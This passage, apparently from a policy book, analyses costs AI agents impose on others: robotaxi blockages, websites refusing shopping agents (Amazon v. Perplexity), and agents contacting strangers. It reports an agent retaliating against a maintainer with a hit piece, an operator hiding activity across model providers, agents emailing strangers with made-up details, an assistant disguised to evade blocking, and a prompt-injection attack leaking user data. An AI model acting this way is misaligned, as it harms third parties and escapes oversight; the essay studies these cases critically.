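SB 1246 comes much closer to requiring the depot than to requiring the 27 technicians. Unless the DMV's guidelines demand much faster arrivals, a firefighter or police officer will still have to deal with most blocked emergencies in the first few minutes. It makes sense for her to act, since she may well be the cheapest cost avoider in those minutes. But an hour earlier, the company could have avoided the problem at lower cost by parking its fleet.

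The $10,000 fine does little to make the company pay for her work. If she drives the taxi away in three minutes, the company owes nothing, and the better she is at moving it, the less likely a fine becomes. Even after a very bad night, the fines would be small compared with the company's revenue. If each of the 31 calls during the blackout had requested a technician for one car, and each car had then obstructed an emergency for another half hour, the maximum total would have been $310,000. By September 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers on more than a million trips a month in California. At an invented average fare of $20, the fines would equal less than half a day's fares.

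The company may worry more about publicity, because from 2028 the DMV will publish quarterly figures for each manufacturer, based on records of obstructions, technicians' response times and requests from officials. A city deciding whether to support a larger fleet could compare these figures. SB 1246 also lets the state commission that sets police training standards charge companies for reviewing their override courses, but not for the hours officers spend taking them.

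A charge for each minute that a car delays an emergency crew would do more to change who pays. At $100 a minute, the company would owe $300 for a three-minute blockage and $3,000 for half an hour. It would have a reason to shorten every blockage, whereas SB 1246's larger fine gives it no reason to cut a 20-minute blockage to five minutes. The charge should depend on the delay, not on who moves the car. If companies paid only when firefighters moved the car, they would have a motive to keep firefighters on the phone with the remote operator.

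At these rates, payment seems unlikely to turn fire departments into contractors for robotaxi companies or make city budgets rely on breakdowns, since a city would earn $300 from an incident like the first one in Austin. A better objection to payment is that money can't give a crew back its fourth member while a house is burning. Payment is fairer than leaving the city to bear the cost, but its main value would be to make such incidents rarer.

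Billing by the minute would need better records than California now collects. Since the spring, companies have had to report how long a car was immobilised and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But the DMV counts a car as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. The Waymos at Sixth and Guadalupe blocked ambulances for several minutes, then apparently drove off by themselves after a call to the company. Under California's definition, they probably wouldn't have appeared in the reports.

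## Must websites accept AI agents sent by their users?

A website owner has more time than a firefighter to react to an AI agent, and the agent is using something she owns. But it may be acting for someone she is glad to serve. Suppose a shopper with an account at the knitting-pattern site tells his agent to buy a pattern there, despite a notice that the site doesn't accept AI agents. The seller would happily sell him the pattern if he placed the order himself. He thinks he should be free to shop with whatever tools he likes, but she thinks it's up to her to decide who or what can use her site.

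### Errands and bulk crawling

The shopper's claim covers only agents that act for a particular person. A bulk crawler copies pages for its operator's own purposes, such as building a search index or training an AI model, and no customer has asked for any particular page. A site that blocks a crawler therefore doesn't interfere with anyone's choice of tool.

Site owners can't easily tell a user's agent from a crawler, because they get the same request either way and can't see why it was sent. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for millions of websites, set up new sites with instructions for all bots to keep out, then asked the AI search company Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers included details from the sites, and Cloudflare accused it of crawling in secret with software disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that its software is a user's agent,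 not a crawler, because it fetches pages when users ask questions.

An errand can also involve so many visits that it burdens the site as much as crawling would. A man who wants a cheaper coat might check the price once a week, but an agent that checks every hour for him makes about 720 visits a month.

### Five ways to say no

The oldest method is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a site that lists which programs may read which pages. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed it in 1994. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, made it a formal standard, RFC 9309. Crawlers that comply fetch the file first and skip the forbidden pages, but others can read those pages without penalty. RFC 9309 states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Robots.txt differs from the conventions that Lewis described, because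 a crawler can gain by breaking the rules even when all the others keep them. It also has little effect on errands that agents run for users, since Google and Perplexity both state in their documentation that pages fetched at a user's request generally fall outside the file's rules.

A site can also check the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or other program sends with each request to identify itself. If the string names an unwanted agent, the site can refuse the request. But a program can send any string, so an agent that copies Chrome's looks like a person using Chrome.

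Sites with accounts can ban agents in their terms of service. Users accept those terms when they sign up, so they have at least agreed to the ban. If a user sends an agent anyway and the site detects it, the site can close the account or sue the user.

A website can block agents based on their behaviour without the agents' cooperation. It looks for clicks that are too fast for a human or IP addresses that belong to data centres, and it may give suspicious visitors puzzles to solve. Its engineers have to keep updating these checks as agents become more humanlike, and their mistakes lock out real people.

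The newest method, Web Bot Auth, uses cryptographic signatures. An agent's maker creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key and adds an expiry time, so a copied signature soon stops working. The site checks the signature against the published key. Unlike a user-agent string, the signature can't be forged without the secret key. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. But people's browsers don't sign their requests, so a site can't tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is a person or an agent that doesn't identify itself.

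| Method | Who must act first | If the agent doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | The site writes the file | It reads the pages anyway |
| User-agent string | The agent's maker names the agent | It passes for a person's browser |
| Login terms | The site writes them and the user accepts | The site can act against the user, if it notices |
| Blocking by behaviour | The site detects the agent | The site keeps searching, and blocks some people by mistake |
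| Web Bot Auth | The agent's maker publishes a key and signs | It arrives unsigned, as people do |

### Amazon's refusal

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant, in 2025. Judge Milan Smith describes how it works in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

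Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products weren't allowed in Amazon's shop, and it repeated this once the assistant started shopping there. Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that would have shown when the assistant was active and let Amazon block it. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the assistant. If it did, that was worse than just failing to identify the assistant, because Perplexity would have disguised it in response to Amazon's refusal.

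Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. Amazon argued in its complaint that it made no difference "that Perplexity's trespass involves code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity had called Amazon's legal threats bullying. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that Perplexity also saw the suit as an attempt to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

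Judge Maxine Chesney at first indicated that the case was close. On 9 March 2026 she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a case is decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's assistant entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. The order barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected. It never took effect, because Chesney paused it for a week and the appeals court then suspended it.

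Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that let people see their contacts from several social networks in one place. Power had messages sent within Facebook's system with users' permission, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court held Power liable, comparing it to a man who has a friend's permission to fetch jewellery from her safe deposit box but arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank may throw him out, and his friend's permission doesn't entitle him to come back. By the same reasoning, a customer's permission alone doesn't entitle an AI agent to use Amazon's site.

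### Who enters the shop

Much of the appeal concerned analogies. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. Perplexity instead compared Comet with Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone considering Apple the shopper. Amazon answered that Safari passively displays pages, whereas Comet's assistant decides where to click.

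On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled for Perplexity and cancelled the injunction. Smith's main argument follows.

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and that word covers people and companies.
2. The assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it can't be the one who accesses Amazon.
3. To access a computer is to enter it, and only the user's browser exchanges messages with Amazon's servers. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions.
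4. So the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and Perplexity doesn't.

For the third step, Smith quoted a technical account from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others. He added that the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts should resolve real doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading, shoppers might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity gain access.

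Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. Only one of the security risks its expert cited involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Amazon also claimed that the assistant might pick a worse price or delivery option, but the court found this too abstract, since customers who chose to use the assistant might blame it rather than Amazon.

The ruling is a weak guide to who should adapt because it depends on the route the messages take. If an agent contacts a site from its maker's own computers, a court could well decide that the maker has entered the site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) therefore advises AI companies to think carefully about how they build their products. But both kinds of agent look the same to the woman who sells knitting patterns. They read the same pages and add the same amount to her bill, so whether the rule protects her depends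 on a design decision she can't observe.

The court also never decided whether Amazon's refusal counted, because it ruled only on who was entering the site. The precedent about the man with the shotgun is therefore still good law for companies that do go in themselves. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and whether different facts about its control over the assistant would change the result. In a footnote, he wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The opinion doesn't require Amazon to let agents in, and Amazon may block any it can detect.

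### From hacking law to contracts

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

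On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, the Meta assistant that also phones shops, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. Both moves rest on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026).

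Contract law has worked for a website before. The data company hiQ won an appeal in 2022 by arguing that the CFAA didn't stop it from copying public LinkedIn profiles. But a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

It is less clear whom Amazon's contract binds. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that the contract's conditions on agents address users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not companies such as Perplexity. The customer might therefore be the easiest to sue. Few shops want to sue their customers, though they can easily close an account.

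Eric Goldman, a law professor, worries in his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, that if sites put up more contractual barriers, people could incur serious legal liability by failing to check whether they had permission to visit. If an agent compared prices at 40 shops and its user needed 15 minutes to read each shop's terms, the user would spend ten hours reading before the agent could save any time.

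### The user's tool and the owner's door

The best argument for the user is that the site has already let him in. He has an account, he pays for what he orders, and he could do everything himself. People have long chosen their own browsers, password managers and ad blockers, and a blind customer may depend on software that reads the page aloud. A shop that could veto tools would have good commercial reasons to block the ones that help customers most, such as an agent that ignores adverts and finds the cheapest offer. Perplexity's spokesman described its case with Amazon as a fight over the right "to choose whatever AI they want", according to Shepparton News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Institute's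 *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

An ad blocker, though, only changes what the user sees on his own screen. An agent acts on somebody else's system, sometimes wrongly, and the shop has to deal with the mistaken order or the stolen password. In 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet pass on its user's private information. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon has similar concerns about Muse's security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

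Amazon's spokeswoman argued that agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions", as delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison has some merit, because delivery apps used to list restaurants without their agreement, and in 2020 California passed a law requiring them to get it first. But a delivery app takes the diner's order and handles the food, while a Comet user orders from Amazon in his own name and Amazon delivers to him.

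A personal shopper is probably a closer comparison. He doesn't announce that he is buying for someone else, and few shop owners would mind, but he leaves if the owner asks him to. By that standard, Perplexity did nothing wrong by launching an assistant that shops for people, but it should have stopped when Amazon told it to. Unlike a shop owner, though, a website owner can't see whom she is asking to leave, so telling agents to leave only works if they identify themselves or she can afford to detect them.

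However, Amazon's own conduct weakens its claim to speak for small shops. In 2025 it launched AI agents of its own, including Buy for Me, which buys goods from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. CNBC reported in January 2026 that small retailers had found their products listed on Amazon without their consent. Amazon told them they could opt out by email, which left the retailers to adapt.

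If a company discovers that its agent has entered a part of a website that was closed to it, the company should promptly tell the site's owner, who has a right to know and may have no other way to find out.

### What unwanted visits cost

The best measurements come from sites that bulk crawlers visit. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the requests that cost the most to serve. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near readers, but it has to serve obscure pages from its central servers, and crawlers read everything. If the two shares measure the same traffic, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

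Even Wikimedia had trouble telling bots from people. In the spring of 2025 it noticed unusually high traffic that appeared to come from people in Brazil. After improving its bot detection, it concluded that many of these visitors were bots built to look human, and that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year.

In May 2024, one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes from Read the Docs, which hosts instruction manuals for software, and the bandwidth cost more than $5,000. Blocking AI crawlers cut the site's daily traffic by about 75% and saved around $1,500 a month.

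This traffic has grown since. TollBit, which helps publishers charge bots for access, estimated in early 2026 that AI bots made one in every 31 visits to its customers' sites in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in 200 in the first quarter. TollBit profits when publishers worry about bots, and its customers may not be typical, but a biased sample alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise.

Agents that run errands for users may cost sites far less. When Comet's assistant buys one item, it loads pages that the customer would otherwise have loaded. Amazon's complaint was mostly about other things, such as security, its tailored shopping pages and the time its engineers spent on blocking. Judge Chesney found essentially undisputed evidence that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 on its response, including many hours of employees' work on tools to detect and block Comet.

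That sum matters because a company can sue under the CFAA only if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. Suppose the pattern seller's new hosting plan costs $40 a month more than the old one, or $480 a year. If her own time counted at $50 an hour, she would also have to spend about 90 hours that year dealing with agents to reach the threshold. Amazon can reach it in a few days, so even a stronger hacking law would mainly have helped Amazon.

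She does have some cheap defences. Cloudflare lets customers on its free plan block known AI crawlers with one click. She could also install Anubis, a free program that makes each visitor's browser do a small calculation before it loads a page. One person barely notices the delay, but a crawler that loads a million pages has to do a million calculations. The programmer Xe Iaso wrote Anubis in January 2025 after Amazon's crawler overloaded a small server that Iaso ran.

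Neither defence would reliably stop an agent like Comet's, which runs in a real browser on a customer's computer and can do the calculation as easily as the customer could. To detect such an agent, a site needs engineers who study how it moves and update their methods when it changes. Amazon can employ them, and it blocked Muse even though Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself. The pattern seller would have to buy detection from a security company or do without it.

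### If every agent had to identify itself

A law could require agents to identify themselves to websites, either with an honest user-agent string or, better, with a signature. This would cost their makers very little, and it is easier than the disclosure agents may owe to people, because a server needs no explanation. The pattern seller could then write a single rule to refuse agents, limit them to ten pages a day or charge them a cent a page. Most of the work of telling agents from people would move from thousands of small site owners to the few companies that make the agents and already know which visits are theirs.

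But an agent that identifies itself is easier to shut out, so its maker has a reason to hide it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of shops refuse agents that identify themselves, and that shops detect and block 30% of the agents that don't. An identified agent gets into 40% of shops and a hidden one into 70%. If the law fined makers for every hidden agent that a shop caught, makers would still gain by hiding their agents unless the fine was larger than the value of a successful visit. If only 20% of shops refused identified agents, those agents would get into 80% of shops and do better than hidden ones even without fines. So an identification rule will be far easier to enforce if most sites admit the agents that follow it.

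Large shops have a motive to refuse agents, regardless of what most sites do. Amazon, for example, sells advertising meant for people and has its own AI products to promote. If every rival agent had to identify itself, Amazon could easily block them all, and customers who rely on an agent because they can't see the page would lose access.

Identification would therefore show a site which agent is visiting, but it wouldn't settle whether the site must let that agent in. Lawmakers could reasonably answer that question differently for the two shops. The pattern seller should be able to refuse agents without giving a reason, since her customers can easily buy patterns elsewhere. A shop as large as Amazon could be required to admit agents that identify themselves on the same terms as its own, unless it can point to a specific problem, such as an agent that stores passwords unsafely. Any site that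 turns agents away should make an exception for customers who need an agent because of a disability.

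## What AI agents owe the people they call, write to and bargain with

A website owner can decide in advance what to do about AI agents, but a receptionist at a hair salon has to answer the phone before she knows who is calling. By then the agent has already used some of her time. How it treats her after that depends partly on what its developers have taught it about people it doesn't work for.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

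*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's wish that its model consider other people's interests as well as those of its principals. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. If Claude phones the salon, it owes the assistant the truth, but it doesn't have to look for the appointment that suits the salon best.

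OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is organised around five values. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Existing norms could give the salon assistant a lot of guidance, since most people know not to ring a shop six times about one haircut. They offer less guidance on things people could never do before, such as phoning 50 restaurants at once.

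The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had a more specific rule, which told models to prefer approaches that were "minimally disruptive" to users and non-users alike. The rule was at the "root" level, which neither users nor developers can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that OpenAI had moved the control of side effects down to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He reports that Claude Opus saw no practical change, given what users could already do, but says the move still made him sad. The user level is an odd place for a rule that protects third parties, because the user who can override it also gains from the disruption.

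None of these passages limits how much of other people's time an agent may use. In its 2025 list of side effects, OpenAI noted that even generating text can use up the user's time and money. The list also includes sending emails but doesn't mention the time recipients spend reading them. Anthropic's call for consideration presumably covers wasting people's time, but an agent could be truthful and polite in 50 calls in a row and still waste it.

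Both companies also tell their models to treat instructions from third parties as information, not orders. This is a sensible defence, because a criminal may have planted instructions in a web page or an email. But it also means that when someone tells an agent "don't call again", the request doesn't bind the agent as an order from its user would. The agent has to work out for itself that the request deserves respect.

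### Google Duplex in 2018

In May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played an audience recordings of Duplex, its phone-calling software, ringing a hair salon and a restaurant. The voice said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered gave no sign of knowing it was software. Critics called this deceptive, and within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. When reporters tried it in June, the calls opened with a statement that they came from Google's automated booking service and that Google was recording them.

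This was an improvement and added only a few seconds to each call, but it didn't shorten the rest of the conversation. The caller also wasn't always a machine. Google told The New York Times in 2019 that people had started about a quarter of Duplex calls and stepped in on about 15% of the rest.

### A thank-you email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, the programmer Rob Pike received an email thanking him for his work. Pike helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the most widely used text encoding. He is sceptical of language models, and Gizmodo's Tom Hawking observed that this made him an unlikely person to send such a message to. Pike responded with a furious public post.

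The programmer Simon Willison traced the email to AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives several AI agents computers, a group chat and a shared goal. The goal that day was "Do random acts of kindness". One of the agents had found Pike's address in the public record of a code change. Nobody at Sage had chosen Pike or approved the message.

Pike objected to receiving the email at all, although it was polite and labeled as coming from an AI system. It would therefore have satisfied a rule that required only honesty and a considerate tone.

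Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, replied that the organisers had changed the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited emails. He admitted they should probably have done this sooner, when the agents started writing to organisations while pursuing an earlier goal. By Sage's own account, the agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, and most contained errors or made-up details. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, which probably limited the harm.

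Binksmith thought the Christmas emails had wasted very little time, which is probably true, since an email takes seconds to delete. But Sage could send them at almost no cost, and so could anyone else. If 10,000 similar projects each had 300 emails delivered, and each email took 20 seconds to deal with, strangers would lose nearly 17,000 hours.

### The code that matplotlib refused

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes how an AI agent with the account name crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement in February 2026. The agent was responding to a "Good first issue", a label maintainers give to easy tasks that newcomers can learn from. This one was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer, so Shambaugh closed the submission. The agent replied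 with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

Shambaugh had plainly said no on a matter that was his to decide, but the agent treated his refusal as the start of an argument. He now had to defend himself in public. Then Ars Technica published an article about the affair with quotes he had never said. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the article's writers had asked a chatbot for quotes from his blog, and that it had made them up because the blog blocks AI agents. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes.

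The agent's operator eventually came forward, anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki, the operator had set up the agent as a social experiment to see if it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh.

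This makes it much harder for AI companies' rules of conduct to protect third parties. A company can train its model to take a refusal well, but an operator can give the model instructions that conflict with that training, or use another company's model for that part of the job. The instructions for this agent, which the operator later released, included the line "Don't stand down". Only the operator could easily have stopped the agent, and Shambaugh had no way of finding out who the operator was.

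### Machine-written reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. From about 2024 they received more and more chatbot-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. People, not agents, submitted many of these reports, but the maintainers still had to read them.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's security reports were AI slop and only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four people reviewed each report, and each of them spent between half an hour and three hours on it. A false report therefore took at least an hour and a half of the team's time. With 19 false reports for every real one, the team would spend at least 28 hours on false reports for each vulnerability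 it found.

Curl tried disclosure first. In May 2025 it began asking people who reported security flaws whether they had used AI, and Stenberg threatened to ban anyone who submitted AI slop. The bad reports kept coming, and at the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for any security reports. This removed the incentive to send false ones, but honest researchers lost their rewards too.

Some reports made with AI were useful, however. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible flaws he had found with AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes and delighted Stenberg. Rogers had put his own time into using the tools well, whereas the senders of slop left nearly all the checking to curl.

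### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly followed Google's example from 2018 and concentrated on disclosure. American law on phone calls goes further and requires consent.

| Rule | In force | Main requirement | Does it cover the call to the salon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | AI systems meant to interact with people must let them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Yes, if the salon is in the EU |
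| California's bot law | 1 July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot online to mislead people about its identity so as to deceive them into a sale or influence their vote | Probably not, because it concerns online accounts |
| US Telephone Consumer Protection Act | 8 February 2024 for AI voices | Callers need consent before using an artificial voice to call a mobile phone or, in most cases, a home | Perhaps, if the salon's number is a mobile |

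The European duty falls on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must inform the person concerned by the time of the first interaction, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the duty covers only systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", so the maker of a general assistant that occasionally emails a stranger might argue that the assistant was intended to interact only with its user.

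The California law is narrower than its nickname suggests. It applies only to deception about a message's content for a commercial or political purpose. The email to Pike wouldn't have broken it even without the notice, because nobody was selling him anything or asking for his vote.

The American phone law dates from 1991, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that its phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" covers AI-generated voices. People can sue for $500 per illegal call. The FCC's rules also require these calls to begin by naming whoever is responsible for them. But the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the law. The law's consent requirement also doesn't cover most business landlines. If the salon's only number is the owner's mobile, an AI company would probably argue that by advertising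 the number, she consented to calls about bookings.

### What disclosure leaves to the person who answers

Disclosure helps the salon assistant decide whether to speak more simply, check the booking twice or hang up. But she still has to respond, and she has already left her customer at the till to answer the phone. Someone who gets an email from an AI has to open it to see the disclosure, unless the sender puts it in the subject line. Shambaugh's knowledge that he was dealing with an agent led to the refusal and then the attack.

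On sales calls, as on websites, developers have a reason to avoid disclosing that a caller is a machine. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When a chatbot revealed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80%. A developer that disclosed this would be at a disadvantage if its rivals could stay silent, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory. The drop also suggests that many customers didn't want to buy from a machine, and without disclosure they couldn't have acted on that preference.

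### Three stronger rules

A stronger rule would require agents to treat a "no" in ordinary words as final. It would have ended the matplotlib affair when Shambaugh closed the request. It wouldn't seriously weaken the defence against malicious instructions, because criminals mostly want an agent to do something, such as send them a password, while a person who refuses only wants it to stop. The developer would have to keep a shared record of refusals. Otherwise, a salon with 200 customers who use the same assistant might have to refuse 200 times.

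Some people have no right to refuse, however. An airline that owes a passenger a refund could avoid paying it if a single "no" ended the matter. The agent should therefore stop after a refusal and tell the user, who could then write to the airline himself or instruct the agent to pursue the claim. If the answer is unclear, such as "we're busy", the agent could ask once whether to call back later.

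Another rule would entitle people to talk to a human on request. Duplex and Muse have both used human callers, so this is possible. If a service made a million calls a day, 5% of the people called asked for a human, and each of those conversations took three minutes, the human callers would work 2,500 hours a day. At $20 an hour, that would add five cents to the average call. By comparison, a four-minute call costs the salon $1.20 if it pays its assistant $18 an hour. But the human would have to come on the line quickly, or the salon's assistant would lose more time waiting than she would have lost talking to the AI. For emails and code, the equivalent is the name and address of somebody responsible, which is what Shambaugh needed.

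Agents could also be required to get a principal's approval of the specific recipient and purpose before contacting a stranger. Approval of a goal would not be enough, because Sage approved a goal that led to the email to Pike. Users would find this tedious, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking for too many confirmations could teach people to approve everything automatically. But some tedium may be useful, because it would restore a little of the restraint people show when they have to contact each stranger themselves.

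### One table, fifty restaurants

Suppose a diner wants a table for four on Friday. In this invented example, 50 restaurants would suit him, one in five has a table free, and each call takes two minutes of a staff member's time. If he phones them himself, he spends three minutes per call, including looking up the number and waiting for an answer. If he uses an agent, he spends two minutes in total instructing it.

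| Method | Average number of calls | Diner's minutes | Staff minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner phones one at a time until he finds a table | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Agent does the same | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Agent phones five at a time until it finds a table | 7.4 | 2 | 15 |
| Agent phones all 50 at once | 50 | 2 | 100 |

Using the agent saves the diner 13 minutes. Phoning one restaurant at a time takes no extra staff time, but phoning all 50 at once takes an extra 90 minutes in total, or nearly seven for every minute he saves. He gets an answer sooner and a choice of about ten tables. At $18 an hour, the extra staff time costs the restaurants $27, which he probably wouldn't pay himself for that choice.

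The agent does more harm if it books all ten tables while he decides, because it then has to cancel nine, and some of those may stay empty. If 1,000 diners used the 50-call method for the same evening, each restaurant would need more than 33 hours of staff time to answer 1,000 calls, compared with a little over three hours if the agents phoned one restaurant at a time.

Disclosing that the caller is an AI would help little. Even if every restaurant then hung up, 15 seconds into the call, 50 calls would take 12.5 minutes of staff time and leave the diner without a table. His own calls would have taken ten minutes.

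The three stronger rules wouldn't prevent this either. No restaurant has refused yet, a human caller would take just as long, and the diner would approve all 50 calls with one tap. Requiring that nobody do more for a machine than for a competent person wouldn't help, because only the total number of calls is excessive, and each restaurant answers just one two-minute call, as it would for a human caller.

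Agents therefore need a limit on how much of strangers' time they use over a whole errand. By default, an agent should use no more than a considerate person would have used to get the same thing done. Here that means stopping at the first suitable table, or perhaps phoning a few restaurants at a time if the diner is in a hurry. In 2025 OpenAI suggested keeping a record of what each agent may do, with fields for its deadline and maximum cost. Developers could easily add a field for the maximum number of people it may contact.

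### Bargaining with somebody's agent

When an agent bargains with someone, that person can lose money as well as time. Dvorak and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran an online experiment in which 3,552 people played short economic games in pairs. One game involved splitting money, and others tested trust and cooperation. In some pairs, ChatGPT made the decisions for one of the players, who still received the winnings.

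People behaved less fairly and cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other player, although a real person still bore the consequences. Their behavior didn't worsen in this way when they were unsure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. They also had trouble telling the two apart, and players handed decisions to ChatGPT more readily when the other side wouldn't know. Disclosure may therefore make a negotiation go worse for both sides. That isn't a good reason to hide the AI's role, but it suggests that an agent should make clear that it acts for a person who will gain or lose.

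In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bargained with each other to buy and sell belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. They made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in all. Employees with a stronger model got better deals, but those with a weaker one didn't notice the disadvantage. They were trading small items, so nobody lost much. But a shopkeeper who uses a cheap agent to deal with customers' expensive ones could lose a little on every sale without finding out why.

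Neither experiment had a person haggle freely with an agent, as a clerk or a private seller would. In that situation, an agent could have an advantage even if it bargained no better than a person, because its user loses nothing by continuing. Suppose a woman is selling a sofa for $100 and values her time at $20 an hour. An agent keeps offering $95, and each message takes her a minute to answer. Once she expects more than 15 further messages, it makes sense for her to accept $95.

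Anthropic's standard of honesty would protect her from some tactics. An agent that followed it couldn't invent a rival seller or pretend that $95 was all its user could afford. But it could repeat its offer all evening without lying, and whether it did would depend on how it interpreted being considerate. A simple default would be for the agent to make its best offer within three or four messages, then stop messaging her unless she replies with a new price.
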